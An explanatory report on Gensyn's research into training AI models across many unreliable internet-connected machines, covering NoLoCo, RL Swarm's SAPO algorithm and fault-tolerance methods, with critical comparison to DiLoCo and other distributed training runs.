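# Gensyn's research on training AI across many unreliable machines: NoLoCo, RL Swarm and Verde

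## Why training usually happens in one data centre, and what Gensyn wants to change

Gensyn is a London company that builds software for training machine-learning models on computers scattered across the internet. Developers usually train models by putting thousands of identical processors in one place, connecting them with very fast cables and running them in step. Gensyn's three main pieces of published research are NoLoCo, a method for training over slow links; RL Swarm, a system in which many small models learn from one another's answers; and Verde, a protocol for checking the work of untrusted machines. They all address whether training can spread across machines that are slow, that drop out or whose operators cheat.

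Where training happens also matters to governments. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), rules that apply above a set amount of training compute (computing power) can work only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), Kryś, Sharma and Egan warn that training with no central coordinator would be harder to detect and shut down. They still expect the largest companies to keep their lead, because spreading out a training run does not reduce the compute it needs.

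### How many processors train one model

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts in small steps. At each step, the computer takes a batch of text, has the model predict every next word or piece of a word, and measures the error. It then calculates the gradient, which gives the direction and distance to move each parameter to reduce the error. It adjusts all the parameters and moves on to the next batch. Most of the training runs in *NoLoCo* (Kolehmainen, Blagoev and colleagues, 2025) had 25,000 such steps.

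Training the model on one processor would take far too long, so engineers make several copies of the model, called replicas, and give each one different text. To keep the replicas from drifting apart, the machines carry out an all-reduce after every step. They combine the gradients of all replicas, normally by averaging, and return the result to each replica. All replicas then make the same update and stay identical, much as if a single machine had read all the text in that step. However, no replica can continue until the slowest one has delivered its gradients.

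When a model is too large for one machine's memory, engineers split it by layers. Each node (a participating computer with its own processor, memory and network link) holds a block of consecutive layers, called a pipeline stage, and passes its output to the node with the next block. The gradients travel back through the same stages. Nodes spend some time idle while they wait for their neighbours, but splitting a model this way needs less bandwidth than the main alternatives. Engineers can also replicate the split model, so sixteen replicas of four stages each occupy 64 nodes.

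According to *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023), the usual way of training requires several thousand devices powered in one place and connected by high-bandwidth cables. It also requires carefully designed software to pass gradients and intermediate results between the devices at each step without leaving any idle.

### What an exchange costs on a home connection

The middle-sized model in the NoLoCo experiments has 1.3 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 2.6 gigabytes, or 20.8 gigabits. The gradient is just as large, since it has one number for every parameter. Sending it once takes 208 seconds at 100 megabits a second, which Kolehmainen and colleagues take as characteristic of consumer internet, and about 0.2 seconds at 100 gigabits a second, their figure for a data centre.

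Ordinary training repeats the exchange at every step. Over 25,000 steps, a single transfer per step would take about 87 minutes in total in the data centre and 60 days over home connections. But an all-reduce needs more than one transfer. In one common arrangement, the nodes pass partial sums up a tree and the result back down, which takes about $2\log_2 n$ successive transfers for $n$ participants. With 32 replicas, that is ten transfers, or nearly 35 minutes per step over home connections, so communication alone would take about 20 months for the whole run. Faster processors would not reduce that time. Compression would, but the home network is a thousand times slower than the data centre's.

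### DiLoCo makes the exchange rarer

DiLoCo, a Google DeepMind method whose name stands for "distributed low-communication", reduces how often the replicas talk. Each replica trains alone on its own share of the data for $H$ ordinary steps, the inner steps; in the main experiment $H$ was 500. Only then do the replicas synchronise, in an outer step. Each one computes how far its weights have moved since the last meeting, and an all-reduce averages these movements:

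$$\Delta = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(\theta_{\text{old}} - \theta_i\right)$$

Here $k$ is the number of replicas, $\theta_{\text{old}}$ is the weights they all started the round with, and $\theta_i$ is the weights replica $i$ has reached. The method treats $\Delta$ as a gradient and passes it to a second optimiser with momentum, so the update keeps some of the direction of earlier outer steps. Every replica starts the next round from the resulting weights. In the example above, 25,000 steps would now need 50 exchanges, and communication would take about 29 hours instead of 20 months.

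Eight replicas that each spend 500 steps on different texts might learn things that do not average well. Douillard and colleagues tested this with a 150-million-parameter model and a public collection of web text, starting from a model that had already had 24,000 steps of ordinary training. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. DiLoCo with eight replicas reached 15.02. Ordinary data-parallel training with the same amount of compute and data reached 15.30 and communicated 500 times as much. A run that made eight times as many updates one after another did better than both, at 14.72, but took eight times as long. Lengthening the interval between exchanges from 50 inner steps to 1,000 raised perplexity by only 2.9%.

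These models were small, with at most 400 million parameters. *OpenDiLoCo*, an open-source replication that included a training run across two continents and four countries, cautions that DiLoCo uses compute less efficiently over a smaller number of steps, so it is not always a substitute for ordinary data-parallel training. Kryś and colleagues point to two start-ups, Prime Intellect and Nous Research, that have since trained models of around 10 billion parameters on processors on different continents over typical internet connections. Those models scored below others of their size, although the start-ups mainly wanted to show that such training was possible.

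Replicas still have to wait for each other in DiLoCo, because the outer step can start only when every replica has finished its inner steps. If seven replicas take one second per inner step and an eighth takes two, then with 500 inner steps the seven finish after 500 seconds and wait another 500. Exchanging less often doesn't reduce their total waiting time, because with 1,000 inner steps they would wait 1,000 seconds half as often. The all-reduce that follows also involves every replica, so one bad connection delays the rest.

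Gensyn and Google agree on this diagnosis. Gensyn's announcement of its method, *NoLoCo*, gives this as the reason for removing the all-reduce. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Decoupled DiLoCo Team, Google, 2026) calls the earlier versions "fundamentally synchronous" and describes a system whose replicas never wait for each other. A central synchroniser collects their weights in the background and goes ahead once a minimum number have reported. Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, reports using this system to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronisation. The links ran at 2 to 5 gigabits a second, which is slow for a data centre but still 20 to 50 times the speed of the home line in the example.

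### Four difficulties

Moving training out of the data centre raises four difficulties: slow links, unequal machines, machines that drop out, and machines that return false results. The word "decentralised" makes it easy to conflate them, but a method can handle one well without addressing the others.

DiLoCo helps most on slow links. It divides the total traffic by $H$, but the Decoupled DiLoCo Team note that it does not lower the peak, because each replica still has to send a full set of weights at each outer step. Over a widely spread network, that synchronisation can take several minutes.

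Machines on the internet also differ in speed and memory. If the group includes a slow laptop, the other machines must wait for it at every synchronised step. The laptop may also have too little memory to hold the model. The 2.6 gigabytes in the example cover only the weights, and training needs several times as much memory for gradients and the optimiser's records. DiLoCo lets different sites use different types of processor, but it assumes matching devices within each site.

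Machines fail even in a data centre, and failures become more frequent as the cluster grows. If each chip fails once a year on average, a cluster of 1,000 chips has a failure roughly every nine hours, and a cluster of 150,000 has one every three and a half minutes. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team simulated that failure rate for a single synchronised run that could not continue on only its healthy chips. The run did useful work 72% of the time on 150,000 chips and 18% of the time on 2.4 million. Home computers would presumably drop out much more often, since their owners turn them off. When a model is split by layer into pipeline stages, losing a node also means losing its layers, and that copy of the model cannot run until another node has them.

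False work isn't a problem inside a company's own data centre, where one owner controls every machine. On an open network, a node may send back invented numbers to collect payment without doing the job, or corrupt the model on purpose. Averaging offers little protection. If one of eight replicas reports a movement a thousand times too large, it shifts the average by 125 times a normal movement, and the all-reduce passes the error to every replica. A system can cope with slow and missing replicas and still be vulnerable to false reports, as Google's newer system shows. Its synchroniser gives each replica a weight equal to the amount of text it processed, squared, divided by the number of steps it took. Both figures come from the replica itself, so one that claimed twice the text it had really processed would count four times as heavily. That design is reasonable among Google's own machines,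 but dishonest nodes on an open network could exploit it.

### Gensyn's aim and its money

Ben Fielding and Harry Grieve founded Gensyn in 2020, according to a notice from Goodwin, the law firm that advised the company (*Gensyn complete $6.5 million Series Seed funding round*, 2022). Fielding is chief executive. His doctorate was in neural architecture search, the automated design of neural networks, according to the start-up investor Entrepreneurs First.

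In *RL Swarm*, Gensyn says it expects machine learning to become "both decentralised and fragmented", with the parameters of today's single large models spread "over every device in the world". Fielding has also given a political reason, quoted in CoinDesk's introduction to a 2025 interview with him, that all innovators, not only the technology giants, "should have the right to build machine learning technologies". In the interview, he raised the problem of false work. If every device in the world could run the same tasks and link models together, he asked, "can they trust each other?" Two people can sign a contract, but he said machines need the assurance "programmatically", through cryptographic, probabilistic and game-theoretic proofs.

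Gensyn began as a marketplace for compute. Tech.eu's *Blockchain-based, AI compute protocol Gensyn raises $43 million in a16z-led round* (2023) describes a protocol that connects buyers with sellers and proves that the seller did the work correctly. It runs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly so that no single party controls it. The venture capital investor a16z crypto led the 2023 round and a $16.7 million round in October 2025 that valued the network at $1 billion, counting all tokens whether issued or not. Gensyn has raised over $78 million in total, according to The Block's *a16z crypto-backed Gensyn launches Delphi, an AI-settled information markets platform* (2026).

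Part of that sum came from selling a token, a tradable digital asset. In December 2025 the Gensyn Foundation offered 3% of the supply for sale and raised $11.7 million after refunds. Gensyn (2025) designed the token for payments on its network, votes on how the network is run, and staking, in which participants put up tokens as a deposit. The token began trading on 29 April 2026 with a fixed supply of 10 billion, according to *Gensyn's Vision*, a summary by the cryptocurrency exchange Binance.

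The company, its investors and the token's holders therefore stand to gain if people believe that AI can be trained outside data centres. Gensyn's first flagship product, Delphi, is a market where people trade on the answers to questions and an AI model settles the outcome. It went live a week before the token and does not train large models. As Fielding told The Block, the protocol takes 0.5% of the trading volume and uses it to buy tokens and destroy some of them, which supports the price. That income can grow even if nobody trains a large model over the network, but Fielding presents the markets as a long-term driver of such training.

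This interest is a reason to look closely at Gensyn's research claims, but hardly a reason to dismiss them. The company has released the code for NoLoCo and RL Swarm, so outsiders can rerun much of the work. Fielding co-wrote the Verde paper and the paper on SAPO, the algorithm behind RL Swarm's shared learning, but not the NoLoCo paper, whose six authors are all at Gensyn.

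## Cluster experiments on slow links and failing machines

NoLoCo, short for "no-all-reduce low communication", keeps DiLoCo's long stretches of local training but drops the all-reduce at the end of each one. Instead, each replica exchanges weights with one randomly chosen partner, so no replica has to wait for the whole group. The replicas can drift apart because no step makes them identical again. NoLoCo counters this drift with one measure during the inner steps and another in the outer step.

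### Random routes between pipeline stages

In ordinary pipeline training, each node always receives data from the same node and passes its output to the same node. Suppose a model has four replicas, each split into a first and a second half. Replica A's first half would always send its output to A's second half. NoLoCo draws new random routes instead, so A's first half may send one small batch to C's second half and the next to B's. The gradients return along the same route as the batch. Each draw pairs the first halves one-to-one with the second halves, so all nodes do the same amount of work.

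Over time, each second half learns from the output of every first half, and each first half receives gradients from every second half. This makes copies of the same stage more similar even if they never exchange weights. To measure this effect, Kolehmainen and colleagues switched off the outer step and compared random routes with fixed ones. Random routes reduced the standard deviation of the weights across replicas by about 15% in a model with 125 million parameters and by about 10% in one with 1.3 billion. These reductions are modest, so keeping the replicas similar must depend mostly on the outer step.

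### The outer step in pairs

Each replica $i$ keeps two sets of weights. The slow weights $\phi_i$ are those it started the round with, and the trained weights $\theta_i$ are those it has reached after its inner steps. Its movement is $\Delta_i = \theta_i - \phi_i$ (the DiLoCo formula above has the opposite sign). For a group of $n$ replicas, the outer step is:

$$\delta_i^{\text{new}} = \alpha\,\delta_i^{\text{old}} + \frac{\beta}{n}\sum_{j}\Delta_j - \gamma\left(\phi_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j}\phi_j\right), \qquad \phi_i^{\text{new}} = \phi_i + \delta_i^{\text{new}}$$

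The first term is the momentum, a fraction $\alpha$ of the replica's previous outer update. The second moves the replica in the average direction the group trained, scaled by the outer learning rate $\beta$. The third, which is new in NoLoCo, pulls the replica towards the group's average slow weights with strength $\gamma$. This term would be zero in DiLoCo because all replicas start the round from the same weights.

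Kolehmainen and colleagues put a minus sign before $\beta$ in their main statement of the rule but a plus sign in most of the convergence proof. The plus must be right, because a minus would move the weights away from what the replicas have just learned.

An illustrative example with a single weight shows this. Two replicas have slow weights of 1.0 and 1.2, and training takes them to 0.8 and 0.9. Earlier momentum is zero, $\beta$ is 0.7 and $\gamma$ is 0.6. The movements of −0.2 and −0.3 average −0.25, so the second term is −0.175 for both replicas. The average slow weight is 1.1, so the third term is +0.06 for the first replica and −0.06 for the second. The new slow weights are 0.885 and 0.965. Both replicas have moved towards their trained values, and the gap between them has shrunk from 0.2 to 0.08. With the minus sign, the first replica would have gone up to 1.235.

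In the main experiments, the groups are pairs, and each replica draws a new partner at every outer step, so information reaches the other replicas over several rounds. Groups of four or eight gave only slightly better perplexity than pairs in a test with the 125-million-parameter model.

Kolehmainen and colleagues also prove that, as the number of outer steps grows, the expected slow weights approach the optimum and their variance is proportional to the square of the inner learning rate. Lowering the learning rate towards the end of training should therefore bring the replicas close together. For pairs, the proof requires $\gamma$ to be larger than $\alpha$, so the pull towards the partner must be stronger than the momentum.

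The theorem assumes a quadratic loss (a bowl with one lowest point), plain gradient descent with a constant learning rate, and nearly independent replicas. The variance result also depends on a conjecture that the paper supports only informally. Language models have far more complicated losses, and the experiments used a different inner optimiser, Adam, with a changing learning rate. The proof shows that the rule is sound in a simple case, but experiments are needed to show whether it trains a good language model.

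### How well the models learned

The main runs compare NoLoCo with DiLoCo and with ordinary, fully synchronised training. These are the final perplexities on C4, a public collection of web text:

| Parameters | Replicas × stages | Fully synchronised | DiLoCo | NoLoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 4 × 2 | 29.1 | 32.1 | 31.3 |
| 125 million | 8 × 2 | 29.1 | 34.0 | 33.1 |
| 125 million | 16 × 2 | 29.1 | 39.1 | 37.7 |
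| 1.3 billion | 8 × 2 | 18.8 | 21.8 | 21.1 |
| 1.3 billion | 16 × 2 | 18.8 | 23.2 | 23.4 |
| 1.3 billion | 16 × 4 | 18.8 | 22.6 | 22.9 |
| 6.8 billion | 16 × 4 | 15.7 | 17.3 | 16.6 |

NoLoCo outperforms DiLoCo in most comparisons, by about 4% for the largest model, but DiLoCo does better in both runs with 16 replicas of the 1.3-billion-parameter model. NoLoCo's advantage is surprising because its replicas differ more from one another. Kolehmainen and colleagues suspect that these small differences act as a regulariser, which discourages a model from fitting its training text too closely, but they did not test this separately.

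Fully synchronised training has the lowest perplexity in every row of the table. For the smallest model, NoLoCo's perplexity is 8% worse with four replicas, 14% worse with eight and about 30% worse with 16. A network of home computers would need far more than 16. The gap seems to be smaller for larger models, at about 6% for the largest, but there is only one run at 6.8 billion parameters.

Part of the gap may come from the settings, because Kolehmainen and colleagues took batch sizes and learning rates from work on conventional training. They doubled the batch size for the 1.3-billion-parameter model on Reddit posts, their second dataset. Perplexity improved for all three methods, but NoLoCo's remained about 7% higher than that of full synchronisation.

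### How much time pairing saves

For the timing tests, Kolehmainen and colleagues trained the 1.3-billion-parameter model on 32 workers and throttled their network cards to imitate slower links. The replicas synchronised every 100 inner steps, and the time reported for each inner step includes a share of the time spent on these exchanges. At 100 gigabits a second, an inner step took almost as long with NoLoCo (1.64 seconds) as with DiLoCo (1.70 seconds). At 100 megabits a second, it took 15.26 seconds with NoLoCo and 61.80 with DiLoCo.

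On a slow home link, pairing makes NoLoCo four times faster than DiLoCo, though still nine times slower than it is on the fast link. A run of 25,000 steps would take about 18 days with DiLoCo over the slow link and 4.4 days with NoLoCo, but only 11 hours with NoLoCo in a data centre.

The fourfold gain is close to the theoretical fivefold. With 32 replicas, a paired exchange takes two successive transfers instead of the ten in a tree-shaped all-reduce, a ratio of $\log_2 32 = 5$. This ratio grows slowly with the number of replicas, reaching ten at 1,024.

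These timings don't apply directly to the runs behind the perplexities in the table, because NoLoCo's main training runs synchronised every 50 steps. Exchanges would then take twice as long per inner step, and the time on the slow link would rise to roughly 29 seconds. Kolehmainen and colleagues also plot perplexity against hours at different network speeds, but they rescaled the time axes for the slower links instead of running the full training over them.

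All the machines used Nvidia H100 data-centre processors and were in well-connected clusters. The main training runs used at most 64 of these processors. For larger groups, Kolehmainen and colleagues simulated random delays in messages and training steps. With 1,024 workers and 100 inner steps per round, DiLoCo fell about 20% behind even when messages took no time, purely because everyone waited for the slowest worker. However, the simulated workers all had the same average speed. A laptop that is always half as fast would still delay whichever partner it drew, and that partner would then be late for its next exchange.

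When Gensyn announced the method, it said that experiments had used "up to 1,000 internet-connected GPUs" (graphics processors) and that validation loss matched standard data-parallel training. The revised paper supports neither statement. Its figures for about 1,000 workers come from the simulation, and the method's perplexities are worse than those of fully synchronised training throughout.

### Other ways to talk less

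NoLoCo is a gossip method, in which each node exchanges information with a few others and the information spreads gradually. Epidemic Learning, an earlier gossip method, averages the weights of random nodes. Kolehmainen and colleagues compared the two on eight replicas of the 1.3-billion-parameter model, with the same interval between exchanges, and NoLoCo learned markedly faster. They attribute this to its use of movements and momentum instead of plain averaging. NoLoCo also did better than PALSGD, in which each replica drifts towards an out-of-date copy of a shared model. NoLoCo's developers ran both comparisons in a setup they chose.

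SparseLoCo, the method in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), still synchronises all replicas, but each sends only the largest changes in its weights, rounded to two bits each. This cuts traffic to less than 2% of DiLoCo's. Each replica also keeps a record of what it left out and adds most of that to later messages. Kolehmainen and colleagues estimate that SparseLoCo and NoLoCo save similar amounts of time, although they calculated SparseLoCo's speed from its compression ratio and did not measure it. Engineers could in principle combine the two methods, since SparseLoCo shrinks the messages and NoLoCo reduces the number of replicas that must wait for each other. Kolehmainen and colleagues leave that to future work.

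### Skipping stages and rebuilding lost ones

NoLoCo changes how replicas synchronise, but pipeline stages still have to pass data to each other at every inner step. One slow or missing node can therefore hold up a whole pipeline. Gensyn has worked on this problem with outside researchers.

*SkipPipe* (Blagoev, Chen and Ersoy, 2025) lets each small batch skip a quarter or a third of the stages. This is possible because language models tolerate missing layers fairly well. Each layer adds a correction to the earlier layers' output, and the rest of the model often works without one of them. Batches never skip the first stage, which matters too much, and they must skip the others equally often. A batch may also swap the order of two neighbouring stages. A scheduler then searches for routes that avoid slow links and keep two batches from reaching the same node at once.

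Blagoev and colleagues simulated up to 20 nodes on H100s, with delays based on real long-distance connections. SkipPipe cut the time for a training step of a 1.5-billion-parameter model by up to 55%. Some of that saving comes from doing less computation. The measurement also leaves out the time replicas need to synchronise, so the saving over a whole run would be smaller. In separate tests, a 500-million-parameter model trained from scratch and a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model both learned about as well per step as with the full pipeline.

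The method also made the smaller model less sensitive to missing stages. When Blagoev and colleagues dropped half of the stages after training, the ordinary model's perplexity rose from 8.59 to 81. The model that had skipped a third of its stages in training rose only from 8.96 to 9.57. They tested this only on finished models, so the result shows that a network could keep answering questions after losing nodes, which is easier than continuing to train.

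CheckFree handles node failures during training. If several nodes hold the same stage and one fails, its replacement can copy the weights from another. Recovery is harder when no copy of the stage survives. One common remedy is to save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights and the optimiser's records, and return to the latest one after a failure. A checkpoint for a 70-billion-parameter model is about 700 gigabytes, which would take around three hours to send at 500 megabits a second. Another is redundant computation, in which each node also holds the next node's stage and runs its forward pass.

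Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *All is Not Lost*, do neither. They fill the lost stage $i$ with a weighted average of its two neighbours:

$$W_i = \frac{\omega_{i-1}W_{i-1} + \omega_{i+1}W_{i+1}}{\omega_{i-1}+\omega_{i+1}}$$

Here $W$ is a stage's weights and $\omega$ is the squared size of its latest gradient. A neighbour with a large gradient still has much to learn, so it counts for more, which lets the new stage take over some of its work. The new stage then trains with a 10% higher learning rate to help it learn its own function. Recovery takes about 30 seconds.

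The first and last stages have only one neighbour each, so a variant called CheckFree+ trains those neighbours to replace them. It runs half of the batches with the first two stages swapped and the last two swapped. The second stage learns to perform the first stage's function, so if the first stage fails, a copy of the second can replace it.

Blagoev and colleagues tested failure rates of 5%, 10% and 16% per stage per hour, on a single machine with eight H100s and simulated network delays. For their medium-sized model, these are the hours of training needed to reach the same validation loss:

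| Failures per stage per hour | Checkpoints | Redundant computation | CheckFree | CheckFree+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 558 | 420 | 368 | 355 |
| 10% | 622 | 420 | 406 | 368 |
| 16% | 634 | 420 | 563 | 461 |

Redundant computation loses nothing in a failure and needs about 10,000 steps, but each step takes 151 seconds. CheckFree+ takes only 91 seconds per step, so it finishes sooner at the lowest failure rate, even though it needs about 14,000 steps because every repair damages the model a little. At a 16% failure rate, the damage adds so many steps that redundant computation is faster.

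Blagoev and colleagues expect real rates to be far lower, because a stage is lost only if all its copies are. If four nodes each had an independent 16% chance of failing within an hour, the chance of all four failing in that hour would be less than 0.1%. But failures are not always independent, since a power cut or a surge in demand for rented machines can remove many nodes at once. CheckFree cannot recover two neighbouring stages that disappear together, and the tests assume that a replacement node is available almost immediately.

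Gensyn has also tried training models with no communication between them. Ersoy, Kolehmainen and Andrade (2025), in *HDEE*, trained separate expert models of up to 135 million parameters on different subjects, using larger models or more steps for the harder subjects, and then combined their predictions. These diverse ensembles had the lowest perplexity in 20 of 21 subject areas, but in seven of those they tied exactly with an ensemble of equal experts.

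### What others have trained over the internet

Other groups have trained much larger models over real internet connections. In 2025 Nous Research ended Consilience, a training run for a model with 40 billion parameters. *The Next Phase of Psyche*, by Nous Research, calls it the largest distributed pretraining run up to then and says the company will now put performance ahead of proving that such training works. A checkpoint from the run scored 24.2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test on which guessing gives 25%.

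In *Covenant-72B* (March 2026), Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues reported training a 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens (pieces of text), the largest run of its kind at the time. Anyone with suitable hardware could join without approval, and a scoring system selected which contributions to use. An average of 16.9 participants contributed to each round, with a cap of 20, and at least 70 took part over the whole run.

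The run used SparseLoCo. Participants trained for 20 minutes, then spent an average of 70 seconds on the exchange, with download speeds of up to 500 megabits a second and upload speeds of up to 110. Their processors therefore did useful work about 94.5% of the time. Prime Intellect's earlier 10-billion-parameter run, INTELLECT-1, reached about 82% with DiLoCo and lighter compression.

Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, against 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which was trained on almost twice as much text. Covenant-72B scored lower on several other tests, including one of everyday reasoning (80.6% against 84.3%). Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, considers the run a meaningful win for distributed training but points out that the model it matches dates from 2023.

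Covenant-72B is much stronger evidence than NoLoCo's cluster tests that training can work over ordinary internet links. It provides little evidence about home computers, because each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200s, which are newer and faster than the H100. With so few participants, synchronising everyone was practical, and compression was enough to make the links usable. NoLoCo's pairing would be more useful with hundreds or thousands of replicas, but nobody has yet shown that the models learn well at that scale.

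Epoch AI, an independent research group, found in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) that the largest training runs over the internet had used about 1,000 times less compute than the leading models of the time. Covenant-72B does little to change that finding. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, its training took about $4.8\times10^{23}$ operations, which is within the range Epoch AI gives for the earlier runs.

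Training runs over the internet had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for the leading models. Based on volunteer computing projects and the Bitcoin network, Epoch AI concluded that today's networks could become 30 to 3,000 times larger, but it still thinks they are unlikely to catch up with the leading models this decade. It considers bandwidth a solvable problem and gathering enough processors a harder one. It also calculates that going from one node to eight with DiLoCo reduces model quality about as much as losing a third of the training compute. If that trend continued, 10,000 nodes would need about six times as much compute as a data centre to train an equally good model.

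## A controlled test and a public run: RL Swarm

In RL Swarm, nodes exchange answers instead of weights. Each node trains its own small language model by reinforcement learning, partly from the other nodes' answers. Text takes up far less space than weights, so a home internet connection is fast enough. The drawback is that the nodes never build a single model together, as they do in NoLoCo.

### Learning from answers a program can check

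Reinforcement learning usually comes after a model has learned to predict text. The model writes several answers to a question, and a program scores each one. For an arithmetic problem, the program might give 1 point if the final number is correct and 0 if it isn't. Training then makes the model more likely to write answers like those that scored well.

GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a widely used method, compares each answer with the model's other answers to the same question. As Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, explain, each answer receives an "advantage":

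$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of answer $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in the group. If a model writes eight answers and two are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update raises the probability of every token in the right answers and lowers the probability of those in the wrong ones.

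If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. This happens often when the questions are hard. A model with a 5% chance of success on each attempt gets all eight wrong about 66% of the time. RL Swarm lets it also learn from other models' questions, where the results may have been mixed.

Sharing answers requires sending very little data. Eight answers of 1,000 tokens each take up about 32 kilobytes, while the weights of a 0.5-billion-parameter model take up a gigabyte. On the 100-megabit home line from the earlier example, sending the answers would take a few thousandths of a second and sending the weights would take 80 seconds.

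### From critique to shared rollouts

In the first version of RL Swarm, every node ran Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on school-level maths problems. Each model first answered the problem alone, then commented on its peers' answers, and finally voted for the answer it predicted the majority would choose and wrote a revised answer. Gensyn reported that models learned faster this way than alone, but its announcement shows curves from only one node in the swarm and none from a model trained alone.

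SAPO (Swarm sAmpling Policy Optimization), the algorithm that Amico, Andrade and colleagues (2025), in *Sharing is Caring*, describe, needs no critiques or votes. A rollout here is the full set of answers that a model writes to one question. Each round has five steps:

1. A node draws a batch of questions with known solutions, and its model writes several answers to each.
2. The node shares some of these questions with the swarm, along with the solutions, its rollouts and instructions for checking them, all as plain text.
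3. It builds a training set from some of its own rollouts and a sample of those that other nodes have shared. Each node decides how to choose them.
4. It scores all the answers in this set with its own checking program.
5. It updates its own model with GRPO or a similar method.

Nodes share answers as plain text, so different kinds of model can take part. A node converts a borrowed answer into its own model's tokens and treats it as if that model had written it, even if the model would have been very unlikely to do so. A node that borrows nothing is doing ordinary reinforcement learning.

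No node has to wait for the slowest machine. According to Gensyn, a node that starts training in round 100 and finishes when the others have reached round 102 skips round 101. If a node disappears, the others lose only its future rollouts. SAPO therefore copes well with slow links, unequal machines and dropouts.

It can do so because each node trains a separate model, which must fit on that node. NoLoCo can split one model across several nodes, but adding nodes to RL Swarm only produces more small models, not larger ones. Amico and colleagues concentrate on models with fewer than 10 billion parameters for this reason. Even for these, Gensyn's software requires either 32 gigabytes of memory or one of a few powerful Nvidia graphics cards, which rules out many ordinary laptops. RL Swarm therefore doesn't test Gensyn's prediction that large models will be spread over every device.

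Other distributed systems use reinforcement learning to train one shared model. Blagoev and colleagues cite the example of LlamaRL, in which one group of devices writes the answers while another updates the weights. Because the model is shared, the second group has to send the new weights to the first.

### Eight models in a controlled test

Amico and colleagues tested SAPO on eight identical copies of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters. Each copy had its own graphics processor, and Nvidia's standard communication library connected them, so the test ran on a cluster rather than over the internet. The questions came from ReasoningGYM, an open-source collection of puzzle generators that produce fresh problems and check the answers. The team chose nine types of task, including basic arithmetic, converting numbers between bases, calendar puzzles and propositional logic.

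Training lasted 2,000 rounds. In each round, every model trained on eight rollouts of eight answers each. The four runs differed only in how many of these rollouts came from other models:

| Own rollouts | Borrowed rollouts | Total reward | Gain over no sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 561.79 | – |
| 6 | 2 | 854.43 | 52.1% |
| 4 | 4 | 1,093.31 | 94.6% |
| 2 | 6 | 945.87 | 68.4% |

Gensyn's public summary, *SAPO, Efficient LM Post-Training with Collective RL*, leads with the gain of about 94%, which is the increase in total reward across all models and rounds. It does not mean that the models ended up 94% more accurate, because a model that learns the same skill sooner collects more total reward. But the two runs with the most borrowing also reached higher peak rewards than the one without sharing, so they did not just learn faster.

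The models that shared also generated fewer answers. A model working alone generated 64 per round, while one that borrowed half of its rollouts generated 32. This is an advantage of SAPO because generating answers takes up a large part of the computation in reinforcement learning. Sharing also helped the models with formatting. Amico and colleagues at first rewarded answers that followed the format the checking programs expected, but dropped this reward because the right format spread through the swarm almost immediately.

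Borrowing six of the eight rollouts gave a lower total reward than borrowing four, and the average reward swung up and down as the models learned and forgot. Amico and colleagues offer two explanations. Good models may get worse when they learn too much from weaker models' answers. The shared pool also deteriorates when every model takes a lot from it and contributes little. With six borrowed rollouts, a model's seven peers together contribute 14 new rollouts per round, compared with 28 when each model borrows four.

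The comparison has a serious weakness. Before borrowing rollouts, the models that shared discarded every one with zero advantage, meaning all its answers had the same score. The models without sharing had to train on all of their own rollouts, including the useless ones. Amico and colleagues present this difference as part of SAPO's flexibility and did not test its effect separately.

The effect could be large. If each answer again has a 5% chance of being right, about a third of rollouts are useful, so a model working alone would have about 2.7 useful rollouts out of eight. A model that borrowed four would have about 1.3 useful rollouts of its own plus the four borrowed ones, or 5.3 in total. That is about twice as many to learn from, even if other models' answers were no better than its own. This advantage shrinks as the models improve and fewer rollouts are useless.

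A fairer baseline would let each model training alone answer extra questions and discard the useless rollouts. This would take more compute, because the model would have to generate all the rollouts itself, but it would show whether learning from others helps or filtering is enough. Without that baseline, the experiment shows that SAPO as a whole did better than plain GRPO, but not that the "Aha moments" described by Amico and colleagues spread from one model to another.

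It is also unclear whether the totals include the scores of borrowed answers. If they do, filtering would raise the totals directly, because most of the rollouts discarded early in training would have no right answers. Amico and colleagues show the spread between the eight models but report no repeat runs with different random seeds, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference between four and six borrowed rollouts is due to chance.

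### Other research on sharing

Two independent groups have since tested related ways of sharing, although neither ran SAPO itself. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Agent Collaborative Reinforcement Learning*, trained pairs of different models on 7,500 maths questions. They compared training alone, simple sharing and a method of their own, HACPO, which adjusts for the differences between the models. These are average accuracies on seven maths tests, in per cent:

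| Model | Partner | Before training | Alone | Simple sharing | HACPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.5 | 68.4 | 58.3 | 75.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B | 78.9 | 79.9 | 69.1 | 81.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.8 | 46.7 | 42.5 | 49.3 |
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B-Base | 28.9 | 35.1 | 29.4 | 39.0 |

Simple sharing was worse than training alone for all four models, and it left the first two worse than before training. GRPO and similar methods assume a model learns from answers written by itself or by an almost identical earlier version. Another model's answers may contain steps the learner would almost never produce, and large updates towards or away from them can disrupt what it has already learned.

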